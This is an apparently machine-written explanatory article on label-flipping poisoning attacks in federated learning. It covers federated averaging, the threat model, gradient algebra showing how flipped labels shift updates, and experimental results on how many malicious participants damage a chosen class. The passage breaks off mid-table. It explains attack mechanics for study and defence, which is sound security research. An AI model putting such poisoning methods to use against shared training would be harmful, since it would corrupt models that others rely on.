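# Label-flipping attacks in federated learning: how mislabelled data from a few participants damages chosen classes

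## Federated learning and the forms of poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that own them. A central server sends the current model to participants such as phones, hospitals or banks, which train it on their own records and return the changed parameters. The server combines these parameters into a new model and repeats the process. In a label-flipping attack, some participants relabel one class of their data as another, such as airplanes as birds, and then train as instructed. The combined model still works for most inputs but makes more mistakes on airplanes.

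McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, because typed text and photographs are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to upload. The idea has since spread to settings with few participants. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *cross-device* federated learning, which can involve up to ten billion phones and other devices, from *cross-silo* federated learning, in which about 2 to 100 organisations train together and are almost always online. *Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026) extends the term to any distributed method that trains models where the data originate, including networks in which every device keeps a personal model. Research on label flipping mostly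 assumes the older arrangement of a server and one shared model.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server first selects some of the available participants; a phone may count as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected participant downloads the current parameters and a training program, which it runs on its own data. The program usually performs stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out how the model's error on them would change with each parameter, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next batch. The participant then uploads the resulting parameters, or the change in them, as its *update*. The server averages the updates into a new global model, and the next round begins. For a typical application on phones, Avent and colleagues give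 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds.

McMahan and colleagues call the procedure federated averaging. Let $P_r$ be the set of $k$ participants that the server selects in round $r$, and let $\theta_{r,i}$ be the parameters that participant $i$ returns. The simplest version, which Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) used in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, gives everyone the same weight:

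$$\theta_r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in P_r} \theta_{r,i}$$

The more common version weights each participant by $n_i$, the number of examples it holds:

$$\theta_r = \sum_{i \in P_r} \frac{n_i}{n_r}\,\theta_{r,i}, \qquad n_r = \sum_{i \in P_r} n_i$$

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the total $n_r$ over the participants in the round, as above. The original pseudo-code by McMahan and colleagues sums over all participants, selected or not, which works as written only when everyone takes part.

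Because the weights add up to one, the server can equally well average the changes. If $\Delta_{r,i} = \theta_{r,i} - \theta_{r-1}$ is what participant $i$ changed, then

$$\theta_r = \theta_{r-1} + \sum_{i \in P_r} \frac{n_i}{n_r}\,\Delta_{r,i}$$

An attacker's influence depends on the weight its update receives in the average. Suppose five participants take part in a round and one has flipped its labels. With equal weights, its update enters the global model at one fifth of its strength. If updates are instead weighted by data size, and the attacker holds 3,000 examples while the other four hold 1,000 each, its share rises to 3,000 out of 7,000, or 43%.

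Averaging the parameters of two networks does not always produce a good model, since networks can do the same job with quite different parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, by training two networks on separate samples of 600 digits. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network. In every round of federated averaging, all selected participants, including any with flipped labels, start from the same global model. An upload trained on flipped labels therefore does not make the averaging fail conspicuously.

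How the data are distributed across participants also matters. Data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when each participant's set looks like a random sample of the whole. If $F_i(\theta)$ is the model's average error on participant $i$'s data and $f(\theta)$ is its average error on everyone's, then IID data satisfy $\mathbb{E}[F_i(\theta)] = f(\theta)$. With *non-IID* data, $F_i$ can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of $f$. Data from phones are typically non-IID because each phone's data reflect one user's habits.

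McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case of uneven data. They sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 participants two blocks, so most participants saw only two digits. A small convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) then needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 rounds with shuffled data and the same settings. Data this uneven makes attackers harder to detect, because an honest participant that holds only two digits also sends updates unlike most others, so an odd update is weak evidence of malice. However, it also limits attackers, because a participant can only flip the labels of classes it holds.

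### Why the server cannot check labels

In centralised training, whoever collects the data can check an image labelled "bird" and see that it shows an airplane. A federated server can't do this because its designers deliberately give it no view of participants' data or training, as Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. A malicious participant can therefore alter her local data "as she sees fit" (*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, 2020).

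On phones there is often no independent record of the right label either. McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for tasks in which labels arise from use. For example, the next word a user types is the label for the words before it, and deleting or sharing a photograph labels the photograph. Because no annotator produced these labels, none can go back and audit a sample. According to Avent and colleagues, the established methods for cleaning poisoned datasets do not carry over directly, because they generally need the data or something closely resembling them. Many systems also use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so the server cannot inspect what a single participant sent.

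A wrong label does not prove an attack. Users sometimes tap the wrong button, and Avent and colleagues treat such noise as a mild form of data poisoning. Accidental errors tend to scatter over many classes, whereas in a label-flipping attack every malicious participant relabels examples of the same *source class* as the same *target class*.

### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning corrupts a model during training, whereas an *evasion attack* leaves the model unchanged and manipulates the inputs it receives after training. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes training examples or their labels and lets training run as usual. In *model poisoning*, the attacker changes the update itself before it reaches the server. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) makes the same distinction and lists label flipping among the most representative data-poisoning attacks. Jung's textbook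 also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning.

Attackers also differ in their aims. An *untargeted* attack, which Wei and colleagues call denial of service, lowers the model's overall accuracy. A *targeted* attack raises errors on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the model working, which makes the damage harder to notice. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms, while Tolpegin and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims at high errors for particular classes, as flipping airplanes to birds does. Avent and colleagues concede that the boundary with untargeted attacks is gradual. In a model with ten equally common classes, airplanes already make up a tenth of the model's inputs, and an attacker who flipped several classes at once would cause general damage.

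Dirty-label, clean-label and backdoor poisoning are easiest to distinguish using a single example, in which a participant holds correctly labelled images of airplanes.

Suppose a participant relabels all its airplane images as birds without changing the pixels. This is label flipping, and *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) describes it as a common example of *dirty-label* poisoning, in which the attacker can attach false labels. If the attack succeeds, the finished model mistakes ordinary airplanes for birds. The attacker need not do anything further, and the error affects anyone who gives the model an image of an airplane.

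Suppose instead that it stamps a small mark in the corner of some airplane images and labels only those as birds. The labels are still false, so this too is dirty-label poisoning, but the mark makes it a *backdoor*. The model learns to associate the mark with birds. It misclassifies airplanes that carry the mark but handles clean ones correctly, so a test on clean images would not reveal the problem. Some backdoors need no mark. Avent and colleagues give the example of a "semantic" backdoor that makes a model classify every green car as a bird. A participant that relabelled only its red airplanes would be planting a semantic backdoor by flipping labels. In practice, the two attacks differ in how much of the class the attacker relabels.

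In the last case, the participant distorts the airplane images too slightly for a person to notice and keeps the label "airplane". This is *clean-label* poisoning, in which the distortion alone misleads the training. Lyu and colleagues explain that it assumes the attacker cannot change labels because some process certifies them. Federated learning has no such process, so a malicious participant has little reason to use this harder method.

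### What the attacker can and cannot do

In Tolpegin and colleagues' threat model for label flipping, each malicious participant can change the training data on its own device but cannot see or change other participants' data. It does not alter the training program or the error function that the program minimises, and it cannot influence how the server, which is honest, combines updates. The adversary may have added devices of its own, broken into existing ones or bribed their owners; the percentage of all enrolled participants that it controls is the *malicious share*, $m$. The malicious participants need to agree on little more than a source class and a target class. They do not need to know what data the other participants hold or what kind of model is being trained.

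Most theory about attacks on distributed training assumes a much stronger attacker than one who only flips labels. In the *Byzantine* model, named in research on faulty computers in networks, a malicious participant may send the server anything, including numbers that no training run would produce. Avent and colleagues note that a Byzantine participant that can see the global model or the honest updates may be able to make its own update resemble the honest ones. A label-flipping participant can send only the update that the standard program computes from the mislabelled data.

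Model poisoning includes data poisoning in a simple sense, because flipped labels reach the server only as a changed update, and an attacker who can write any update could write that one. It is less clear whether some harmful updates could not be produced by any poisoned dataset. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal statement of this. Experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues also suggested that it is stronger. They found dirty-label poisoning ineffective in their federated setting, even with about as many mislabelled examples as a participant's entire dataset. However, their attacker controls exactly one participant, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when a tenth of the participants flip the same pair of classes.

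A defence that withstands Byzantine participants should therefore also withstand label flipping. However, Bhagoji and colleagues point out that work on Byzantine attacks usually assumes the attacker wants to ruin the training as a whole, so a defence proven to converge to a good model on average may still fail to protect a particular class. Avent and colleagues raise the possibility that the Byzantine model assumes a stronger attacker than necessary, and that a defence built only for data poisoning could do better.

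Label flipping is the weaker attack, but it is worth studying partly because it is easy to carry out. Tolpegin and colleagues stress that a non-expert can do it, that it takes little time or energy on a small device, and that it doesn't require changing the software supplied by the server's operator. Because the software is unchanged, some otherwise promising checks would miss the attack. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone's hardware might one day attest that it computed an update correctly from images its own camera took. A participant with flipped labels would pass, because the images and the computation are both genuine. The attack's ease also increases the number of potential attackers. Lyu and colleagues expect model poisoning to come from organisations rather than owners of consumer devices, because it requires technical skill and computing power. Avent and colleagues think that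 far more participants may be able to poison data than updates, especially in federated learning across phones.

### Measuring the damage

Three measures recur in the experiments. *Accuracy* is the percentage of test examples that the model labels correctly. *Class recall* is the same percentage within one class, or $TP/(TP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of test examples of the class that the model gets right and $FN$ is the number it gets wrong. *Attack success rate* is the percentage of source-class test examples that the model labels as the target class. The invented figures below show all three measures for a model with three classes and 100 test images of each, before and after an airplane-to-bird attack. For simplicity, the attack leaves the results for birds and ships unchanged.

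| Test images | Model says airplane | Model says bird | Model says ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 airplanes, honest model | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 airplanes, poisoned model | 45 | 44 | 11 |
| 100 birds, either model | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| 100 ships, either model | 5 | 2 | 93 |

The unpoisoned model gets 85 + 90 + 93 = 268 of 300 images right, an accuracy of 89.3%. The poisoned one gets 228 right, or 76%. Recall for airplanes falls much further, from 85% to 45%. With ten classes of 100 images and the same 40 extra mistakes, accuracy would drop by only four percentage points, which is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a targeted attack, and it becomes less useful as the number of classes grows.

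The attack success rate is 44%. It should be compared with a baseline, because the honest model already mistook 5 airplanes for birds. Tolpegin and colleagues call this number the *baseline misclassification count* for a pair of classes. Recall and attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because the poisoned model also classified 11 airplanes as ships. A poisoned model that classified half of all airplanes as ships would have low recall for airplanes but also a low attack success rate, because the attacker wanted them classified as birds.

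Even together, these two measures miss a loss of precision, the share of images given a label that belong to that class. Recall for birds stays at 90%, but the label "bird" becomes less reliable. The honest model applied it to 97 images, 90 of which were birds. The poisoned model applies it to 136, and about a third of those are something else. Anyone who acts on the model's output, rather than testing it class by class, will notice the loss of precision first.

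### From support vector machines to federated learning

Label flipping is older than federated learning. Researchers studied it in 2011 and 2012 against support vector machines, classifiers that draw a single boundary between two classes. Lyu and colleagues credit the attack to a 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues. In these early studies, all the training data was in one place. A malicious contributor in that setting usually submits its bad data once, before training starts, while a federated participant may return round after round and can change its data as the model develops.

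Studies of poisoning in federated learning followed in 2018. Fung and colleagues studied attackers who run many participant accounts at once. Bhagoji and colleagues studied a single participant that poisons its updates, and used mislabelled data for comparison. At the end of 2019, Avent and colleagues still listed the gap between data poisoning and model poisoning as unmeasured. In 2020, Tolpegin and colleagues at Georgia Tech focused on label flipping and varied the share of malicious participants from 2% to 50%.

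## What a flipped label does to a participant's update

A participant that flips its labels runs the same training program as everyone else, so the false labels can affect the global model only through the gradients it computes. A gradient lists how fast the error would rise as each parameter increases. For the most common type of classifier, a few lines of algebra show exactly how a flipped label changes the gradient.

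### The gradient at the output layer

The early layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers $h$, its *features*. The last layer has one output per class. Output $c$ computes a score $o_c = w_c^\top h + \beta_c$ from the features, using its own weights $w_c$ and a constant $\beta_c$. The *softmax* function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

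The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, which for an example with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. It is close to zero when the model gives the label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Inserting the softmax formula gives

$$L = -o_y + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $o_c$ is $p_c$, and the term $-o_y$ contributes $-1$ if $c$ is the label and nothing otherwise. Writing $y_c = 1$ for the labelled class and $y_c = 0$ for all others,

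$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p_c - y_c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h$$

Training raises a class's score when its gradient entry is negative and lowers it when the entry is positive. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) and *FL-Defender* (2022) both derive these gradients to explain the attack.

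Suppose a participant changes an example's label from the source class $s$ to the target class $t$. Then $y_s$ drops from 1 to 0, and $y_t$ rises from 0 to 1. The gradient increases by 1 at the source output and decreases by 1 at the target output, whatever the model currently predicts. For the weights of these two outputs, the gradient changes by the features $h$ and by $-h$, respectively. The gradients at all other outputs do not change, because their $y_c$ stays 0 and the probabilities do not depend on the label.

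The flip also affects the earlier layers. The logarithm in the loss is the same under either label, so the loss with the false label differs from the loss with the true one by $o_s - o_t$. Training on the flipped example therefore adds one goal to honest training, lowering the source score relative to the target score, and this goal acts on every parameter that affects either score. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, likewise conclude that in deep networks generally, a wrong label enters the gradient only through the term $p - y$.

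Relabelling the whole source class has a further effect. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) point out in *Federated Art Chase* that the gradient for $\beta_c$ can be negative only if class $c$ occurs among the labels, and they use this to show how a server can infer private labels from an update. A participant that has relabelled all its airplanes has no example left with the label "airplane", so every image it holds, including ships, pushes the airplane constant down. An honest participant that owns no airplanes also pushes it down, but less strongly, because a reasonably trained model already gives its images a low airplane probability.

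### One flipped update among five

Suppose five participants each hold the same image of an airplane, and the global model gives it probabilities of 0.7 for airplane, 0.2 for bird and 0.1 for ship. One of the five has relabelled its copy as a bird. Each participant takes one gradient step, and the server averages the results with equal weights.

| | Airplane | Bird | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
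| Honest gradient | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flipped gradient | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average of four honest and one flipped | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The average gradient at the airplane output is still negative, so the model still learns that the image shows an airplane, but at a third of the speed it would have if every participant were honest. At the bird output, one flipped gradient of −0.8 cancels four honest gradients of 0.2, so the model stops learning that the image is not a bird. The gradient at the ship output is unaffected.

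Flipping a label does more harm than contributing nothing. If the fifth participant had no airplane images and contributed a gradient of zero, the average at the airplane output would have been −0.24 instead of −0.30. The flipped label moves the average to −0.10, more than three times as far from −0.30.

If the attacker instead has a weight of 43%, as in the earlier example of averaging by data size, and airplanes make up the same share of every participant's data, the average becomes (0.13, −0.23, 0.10). The combined step then lowers the airplane score and raises the bird score, even though honest participants still supply most of the data. The model may still not end up calling the image a bird, because the push changes as the probabilities change.

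### The threshold at one half

Let $b$ be the fraction of all source-class examples, across all participants, that carry the target label. If participants hold equal numbers of source-class examples and malicious ones flip all of theirs, $b$ equals the malicious share. The average loss on these examples is

$$L(b) = -(1-b)\log p_s - b\log p_t$$

and the average gradient is $p_s - (1-b)$ at the source output, $p_t - b$ at the target output and $p_c$ elsewhere. Training comes to rest when all of these reach zero, which happens at

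$$p_s = 1-b, \qquad p_t = b$$

with a probability of zero for every other class. These are also the values at which the loss is lowest. In other words, the model learns to report how often each label occurs. With 20% of airplanes flipped, its airplane probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and stops there. With 43% flipped, it falls from 0.7 to 0.57 and stops there. The answer is "airplane" in both cases, and it changes to "bird" only when $b$ exceeds one half.

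An ideal model would therefore lose no recall until half of the source class was flipped, and then lose all of it. But its confidence would fall steadily from the first flipped example, so a system that acts only on predictions above 90% confidence would stop recognising airplanes once more than a tenth were flipped.

The threshold is lower for images that are already ambiguous. Suppose that, among honestly labelled images that look like a given one, a fraction $q$ are airplanes and the rest are birds. After the attack, only $q(1-b)$ carry the label "airplane", and the best answer is "bird" once this is below one half. With a tenth of airplanes flipped, the best answer is "bird" for every image with $q$ below 0.56. Most photographs of airplanes are much clearer than this, so the ideal model would lose only a little recall below the threshold.

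### Which premises federated training breaks

The threshold depends on three assumptions. The model must be flexible enough to give the source class whatever probabilities minimise the loss, without memorising the labels of individual images. The flipped share must be the same in every round. Each participant must also take a single gradient step per round, so that averaging the updates is equivalent to taking one step on the pooled data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a setting that meets the last two assumptions, because every participant sends one gradient-based message in every iteration. Federated averaging normally violates both of these assumptions.

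The malicious share of participants varies from round to round because the server selects only some participants each time. Tolpegin and colleagues had 50 participants and selected 5 per round. If 5 of the 50 are malicious and selection is random, 58% of rounds contain no malicious participant, 35% contain one, and 7% contain two or more, a share of at least 40%. The share averages 10% over many rounds, but the model moves towards the honest solution in most rounds and away from it in others, so the damage at the end depends on when training stops.

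Participants also take many steps before they report back. Tolpegin and colleagues had each participant go through all its data once per round. Jebreel and colleagues mostly used three passes, which comes to more than 200 steps in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. After the first step, a malicious participant's model differs from the one it would have had with true labels, so its probabilities and all its later gradients differ too. Every airplane in its data is labelled a bird, so it trains towards an airplane probability of 0 rather than the compromise of $1-b$. The server then averages parameters that have moved some way towards different targets, and the result is not guaranteed to minimise the pooled loss.

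The rule that a flip changes only two outputs is also exact only for the first step. An experiment by Jebreel and colleagues indicates how well it holds over a full round. They had one participant train a network of about 11 million parameters on its share of CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs, and compared the magnitudes of the two updates and the angle between them.

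| Part of the update | Honest magnitude | Flipped magnitude | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Source and target outputs | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| All other outputs | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The other outputs also changed, but far less than those for cats and dogs, where the flipped update was almost three times as large and pointed largely the opposite way. These figures are approximate, because the magnitudes for the two groups of outputs do not quite combine to that of the output layer. The difference nearly disappears in the update as a whole. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this partly to the early layers, which extract features that many classes share. Some defences therefore look only at the output layer.

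The premise about flexibility can fail, in federated and centralised training alike, when a model is too flexible. For *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the networks reproduced every training label, including the false ones. With 30% of dogs mislabelled as cats, such a network mistakes roughly 30% of *new* dogs for cats and leaves other classes unaffected. An ideal model would have mistaken almost none. Nakkiran and Bansal describe the network as sampling from the labels it has seen instead of choosing the most common one. They prove a version of this for the simplest memorising classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training dogs are mislabelled, there is about a 30% chance that the training dog most similar to a new one is among them. Errors in a model of this kind grow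 in proportion to $b$, with no threshold.

In federated learning experiments, damage can begin below or above the threshold. Tolpegin and colleagues found that recall on the source class already fell when a tenth of participants were malicious. Ambiguous images, memorised labels, uneven rounds and long local training could each have contributed, but the experiment was not designed to separate their effects.

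Perifanis and Pavlidis found much less damage than the theory predicts. They took a classifier of hand-drawn sketches that was already accurate and had ten participants train only its last layer for 50 rounds. The attack success rate was 0.60% with 2.2% of the source class relabelled, and 12.60% with 64.3% relabelled. At 64.3%, an ideal model would have classified nearly every source image as the target class. A likely reason for the difference is that the model hardly changed during training. With no labels flipped, its accuracy on a fixed set of sketches was 97.66% before the 50 rounds and 97.64% after. Training only the last layer also limits how much the model can change, since its features stay fixed. The half-way mark is therefore a useful reference point for what flipped labels do in the long run, but it does not reliably predict how many malicious participants a particular system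 can tolerate.

### A gap that grows with training

In the example above, the flipped gradient was larger than the honest one. It is not larger at the start of training, but the difference grows as the model improves. The table shows one airplane at three stages of honest training. "Length" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the last column shows what the average at the airplane output would be if one of five participants flipped the airplane's label at that stage.

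| Probabilities (airplane, bird, ship) | Length of honest gradient | Length of flipped gradient | Average at the airplane output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.47 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.07 | −0.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.39 | +0.18 |

As $p_s$ approaches 1, the honest gradient $p_s - 1$ vanishes because honest participants have nothing left to correct. The flipped gradient approaches +1 at the source output and −1 at the target output. A single attacker among five could only slow learning at an earlier stage, but now reverses it until $p_s$ drops to 0.8, where the average gradient returns to zero. The same asymmetry helps honest participants after an attack ends, because an airplane misclassified as a bird gives them a large gradient, so early damage tends to fade.

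Wei and colleagues observed the gap in training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, with 100 participants, of whom 10 took part in each round. The length of honest updates fell towards zero during training, while poisoned updates stayed about the same length and were consistently larger. Each participant took 100 steps per round, so the pattern evidently does not depend on the single-step premise. At one point Wei and colleagues argue that poisoning works better late in training and that this produces the larger gradients, but at another they argue that the larger gradients make late poisoning work better. The algebra supports the second explanation, because the size of the gradients follows from the model's confidence in the true class, whether or not the attack has had any success.

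Under constant poisoning, the gap is bounded. If the model settles at $p_s = 1-b$, honest participants still have an error of $b$ on every source-class example, and malicious ones have an error of $1-b$. With a tenth of the examples flipped, the flipped gradient is nine times as long as the honest one, and at one half the two are equal. Neither side's gradient at the source and target outputs disappears, because each side's updates keep undoing the other's. Jebreel and colleagues similarly found that, with 10% and with 30% of participants malicious, the gradients at the source and target outputs remained larger throughout training than those at the other outputs, where all participants agree and the errors shrink. They compared outputs, whereas Wei and colleagues compared honest with poisoned updates, but both findings follow from the same disagreement over the source class. A flipped gradient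 cannot grow indefinitely either, since no entry of $p - y$ exceeds 1 in size, and Peng and colleagues use a bound of this kind in a proof about plain averaging.

Research on accidental label errors in centralised training supports this account. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random. It first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later memorised the false ones. They proved that a simple linear classifier goes through the same phases. At the start, $p - y$ is about equally large for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction of training. As the model improves, $p - y$ shrinks for correct labels and grows for wrong ones, until the wrong labels dominate. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) gives the same explanation.

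*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that when each step uses the entire training set, a network can fit mislabelled examples faster than correct ones during its first few updates. On MNIST with randomly corrupted labels, accuracy on the correct labels soon overtook accuracy on the false ones. The effect weakens or disappears with small batches, because a step that helps to memorise the false labels in one batch rarely helps with those in the next. Participants in federated learning usually train on small batches, but the false labels in these experiments were random. Malicious participants all make the same substitution, so a step that helps to fit one flipped airplane should also help to fit the others.

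## How many malicious participants it takes

Papers on label flipping usually measure the size of an attack by the percentage of participants who are malicious. The same percentage can leave one system unharmed and destroy another's accuracy on a class. The damage depends more directly on how many malicious participants take part in a given round and how much of the source class's data they hold.

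### Three different shares

Let $N$ be the number of enrolled participants, $M$ the set of malicious ones, and $s_i$ the number of source-class examples that participant $i$ holds. As before, $P_r$ is the set of $k$ participants in round $r$. If malicious participants flip every source-class example they have, then

$$\text{malicious share} = \frac{|M|}{N}, \qquad \text{round share} = \frac{|M \cap P_r|}{k}, \qquad \text{flipped share } b = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

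If every participant holds the same number of source-class examples and takes part in every round, the malicious share of all participants equals both the malicious share of each round and the share of source-class examples with flipped labels. When participants are selected at random, the malicious share of each round varies around the overall share. If source-class examples are unevenly distributed, the share with flipped labels can be far above or below both.

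In a hypothetical group of 21 hospitals training a classifier of medical scans, a specialist centre holds 800 of the 1,000 scans of a rare disease, and the other 20 hospitals hold 10 each. If only the centre flips its labels for this disease, 4.8% of the participants are malicious and 80% of the disease's labels are flipped. If ten of the other hospitals do so instead, 47.6% of the participants are malicious, but only 10% of the disease's labels are flipped.

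Now suppose the server selects five hospitals per round. The specialist centre takes part in 24% of rounds. In those rounds, the round share of malicious participants is 20%, but 800 of the 840 scans of the disease, or 95%, carry a false label. In all other rounds, both figures are zero. If the server weights updates equally instead of by data size, the centre's update makes up only one fifth of the combined update.

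Perifanis and Pavlidis tested label flipping on hand-drawn sketches, with malicious participants relabelling their circles as donuts. The ten participants held unequal numbers of sketches from each class. All ten took part in every round, so malicious participants made up the same share of each round as of the whole group.

| Malicious participants | Their weight in the average | Circles relabelled | Attack success rate |
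|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.60% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.60% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.60% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.60% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.80% |

When five participants with half the total weight were malicious, the model labelled 3 of 500 test circles as donuts, the same number as without an attack. Three malicious participants did more damage than five because they held 888 of the 1,381 circles. The group of five held only 296 circles and included one of those three, so the other two must have held at least 43% of all circles between them.

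The order of these results is more reliable than their exact values. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting only once. The model had already seen 403 of the 500 test circles during its earlier centralised training, which may have made its predictions for them harder to flip. With three malicious participants, the success rate was still rising when training stopped, from 11.80% in round 40 to 12.60% in round 50.

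The damage depends on how the false labels are spread across participants, as well as on the total share flipped. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, and varied both the percentage of malicious participants and the percentage of labels each of them flipped. For the same total of flipped labels, some models were more robust when a few participants flipped many labels each, and others when many participants flipped a few each. These attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the result may not apply to attacks on a single pair of classes. It is consistent with the earlier point that averaging separately trained models differs from training one model on the pooled data.

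### The experiments of 2020

Tolpegin and colleagues avoided uneven data by dividing the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 participants. Each received about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 100 per class. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network with six convolutional and two dense layers, which reached 79.90% accuracy when trained centrally on clean data. A smaller network with two convolutional layers reached 91.75% on Fashion-MNIST. In the federated experiments, the server selected 5 participants per round for 200 rounds, by which time both models had stopped improving.

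At the start of each run, the researchers chose the malicious participants at random and had them relabel every example of the source class. These participants made up 10% of the total, except in experiments that varied this share. The researchers repeated each setting ten times and averaged the results. Because the data were IID across participants, the share of source-class examples with flipped labels was about the same as the share of participants who were malicious, and only the malicious share of each round's participants fluctuated.

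The attacks targeted three pairs of classes in each dataset: one that an unpoisoned model often confuses, one that it rarely confuses, and one in between. The table shows the loss of recall on the source class in percentage points. The second column shows how many of 1,000 test images of the source class the unpoisoned model misclassified.

| Source → target | Confused without attack | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
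|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 1.42 | 2.93 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 0.69 | 3.75 | 6.04 | 15 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 0 | 3.21 | 7.92 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 0.61 | 7.16 | 16 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | −1 | 2.19 | 7.34 | 9.81 | 19.9 | 39 | 43.4 |

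One malicious participant in 50 had hardly any effect. Two in 50 reduced recall by up to 7 points, and five reduced it by 2 to 16. When at least 30% of participants were malicious, recall fell by at least 19 points for every pair of classes. At 40%, recall for dogs fell from 69.2% to zero, while the model's overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The number of malicious participants needed also depends on the pair of classes. With 20% of participants malicious, coats lost 29.2 points and trousers only 2.41. At 30%, the loss for coats was about the same, but the loss for trousers rose to 40.3 points. The pairs that the model already confused most were not consistently the most vulnerable.

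Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because the paper's figures are not always consistent. The text gives the loss for coats as about 10% with 4% of participants malicious and about 20% with 10%, but the table gives 7.16 and 16 points. Part of this gap could come from rounding and from expressing the loss relative to the original recall, which was about 87%. The differences between this table and a second one in the paper, for a malicious share of 10%, are harder to explain. The second table gives a loss of 9.96 points for coats instead of 16, 6.28 for airplanes instead of 10.2, and 6.12 for dogs instead of 7.92. Both tables average ten runs, and the second reports a standard deviation of at most 1.45 points in source recall. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the general rise in losses as the malicious share grows from 10% to 40%, but they could explain the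 ranking of pairs at 10%.

### Why recall collapses before the half-way mark

In the idealised model of training, the classifier still recognises the source class until half of that class's examples carry the target label. Tolpegin and colleagues found that recall for dogs fell by a third when 20% of participants were malicious, and that the classifier stopped recognising dogs at 40%. The damage occurred below one half partly because the server drew only five participants at a time.

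If $a$ of the $N$ participants are malicious and every group of $k$ is equally likely, the number $X$ of malicious participants in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = j) = \frac{\binom{a}{j}\binom{N-a}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to choose $j$ malicious and $k-j$ honest participants, and the denominator is the number of possible groups. With 5 malicious participants among 50, 1,221,759 of the 2,118,760 possible groups contain no malicious participants, which is the 58% given earlier. The table extends this calculation to the other shares of malicious participants. Its last column restates the results for dogs as a percentage of their original recall. The probabilities are based on uniform selection, but Tolpegin and colleagues say that selection depends on availability.

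| Malicious among 50 | None in the round | One | Two | Three or more | Dog recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2%) | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 (4%) | 80.8% | 18.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 (10%) | 57.7% | 35.2% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 11% |
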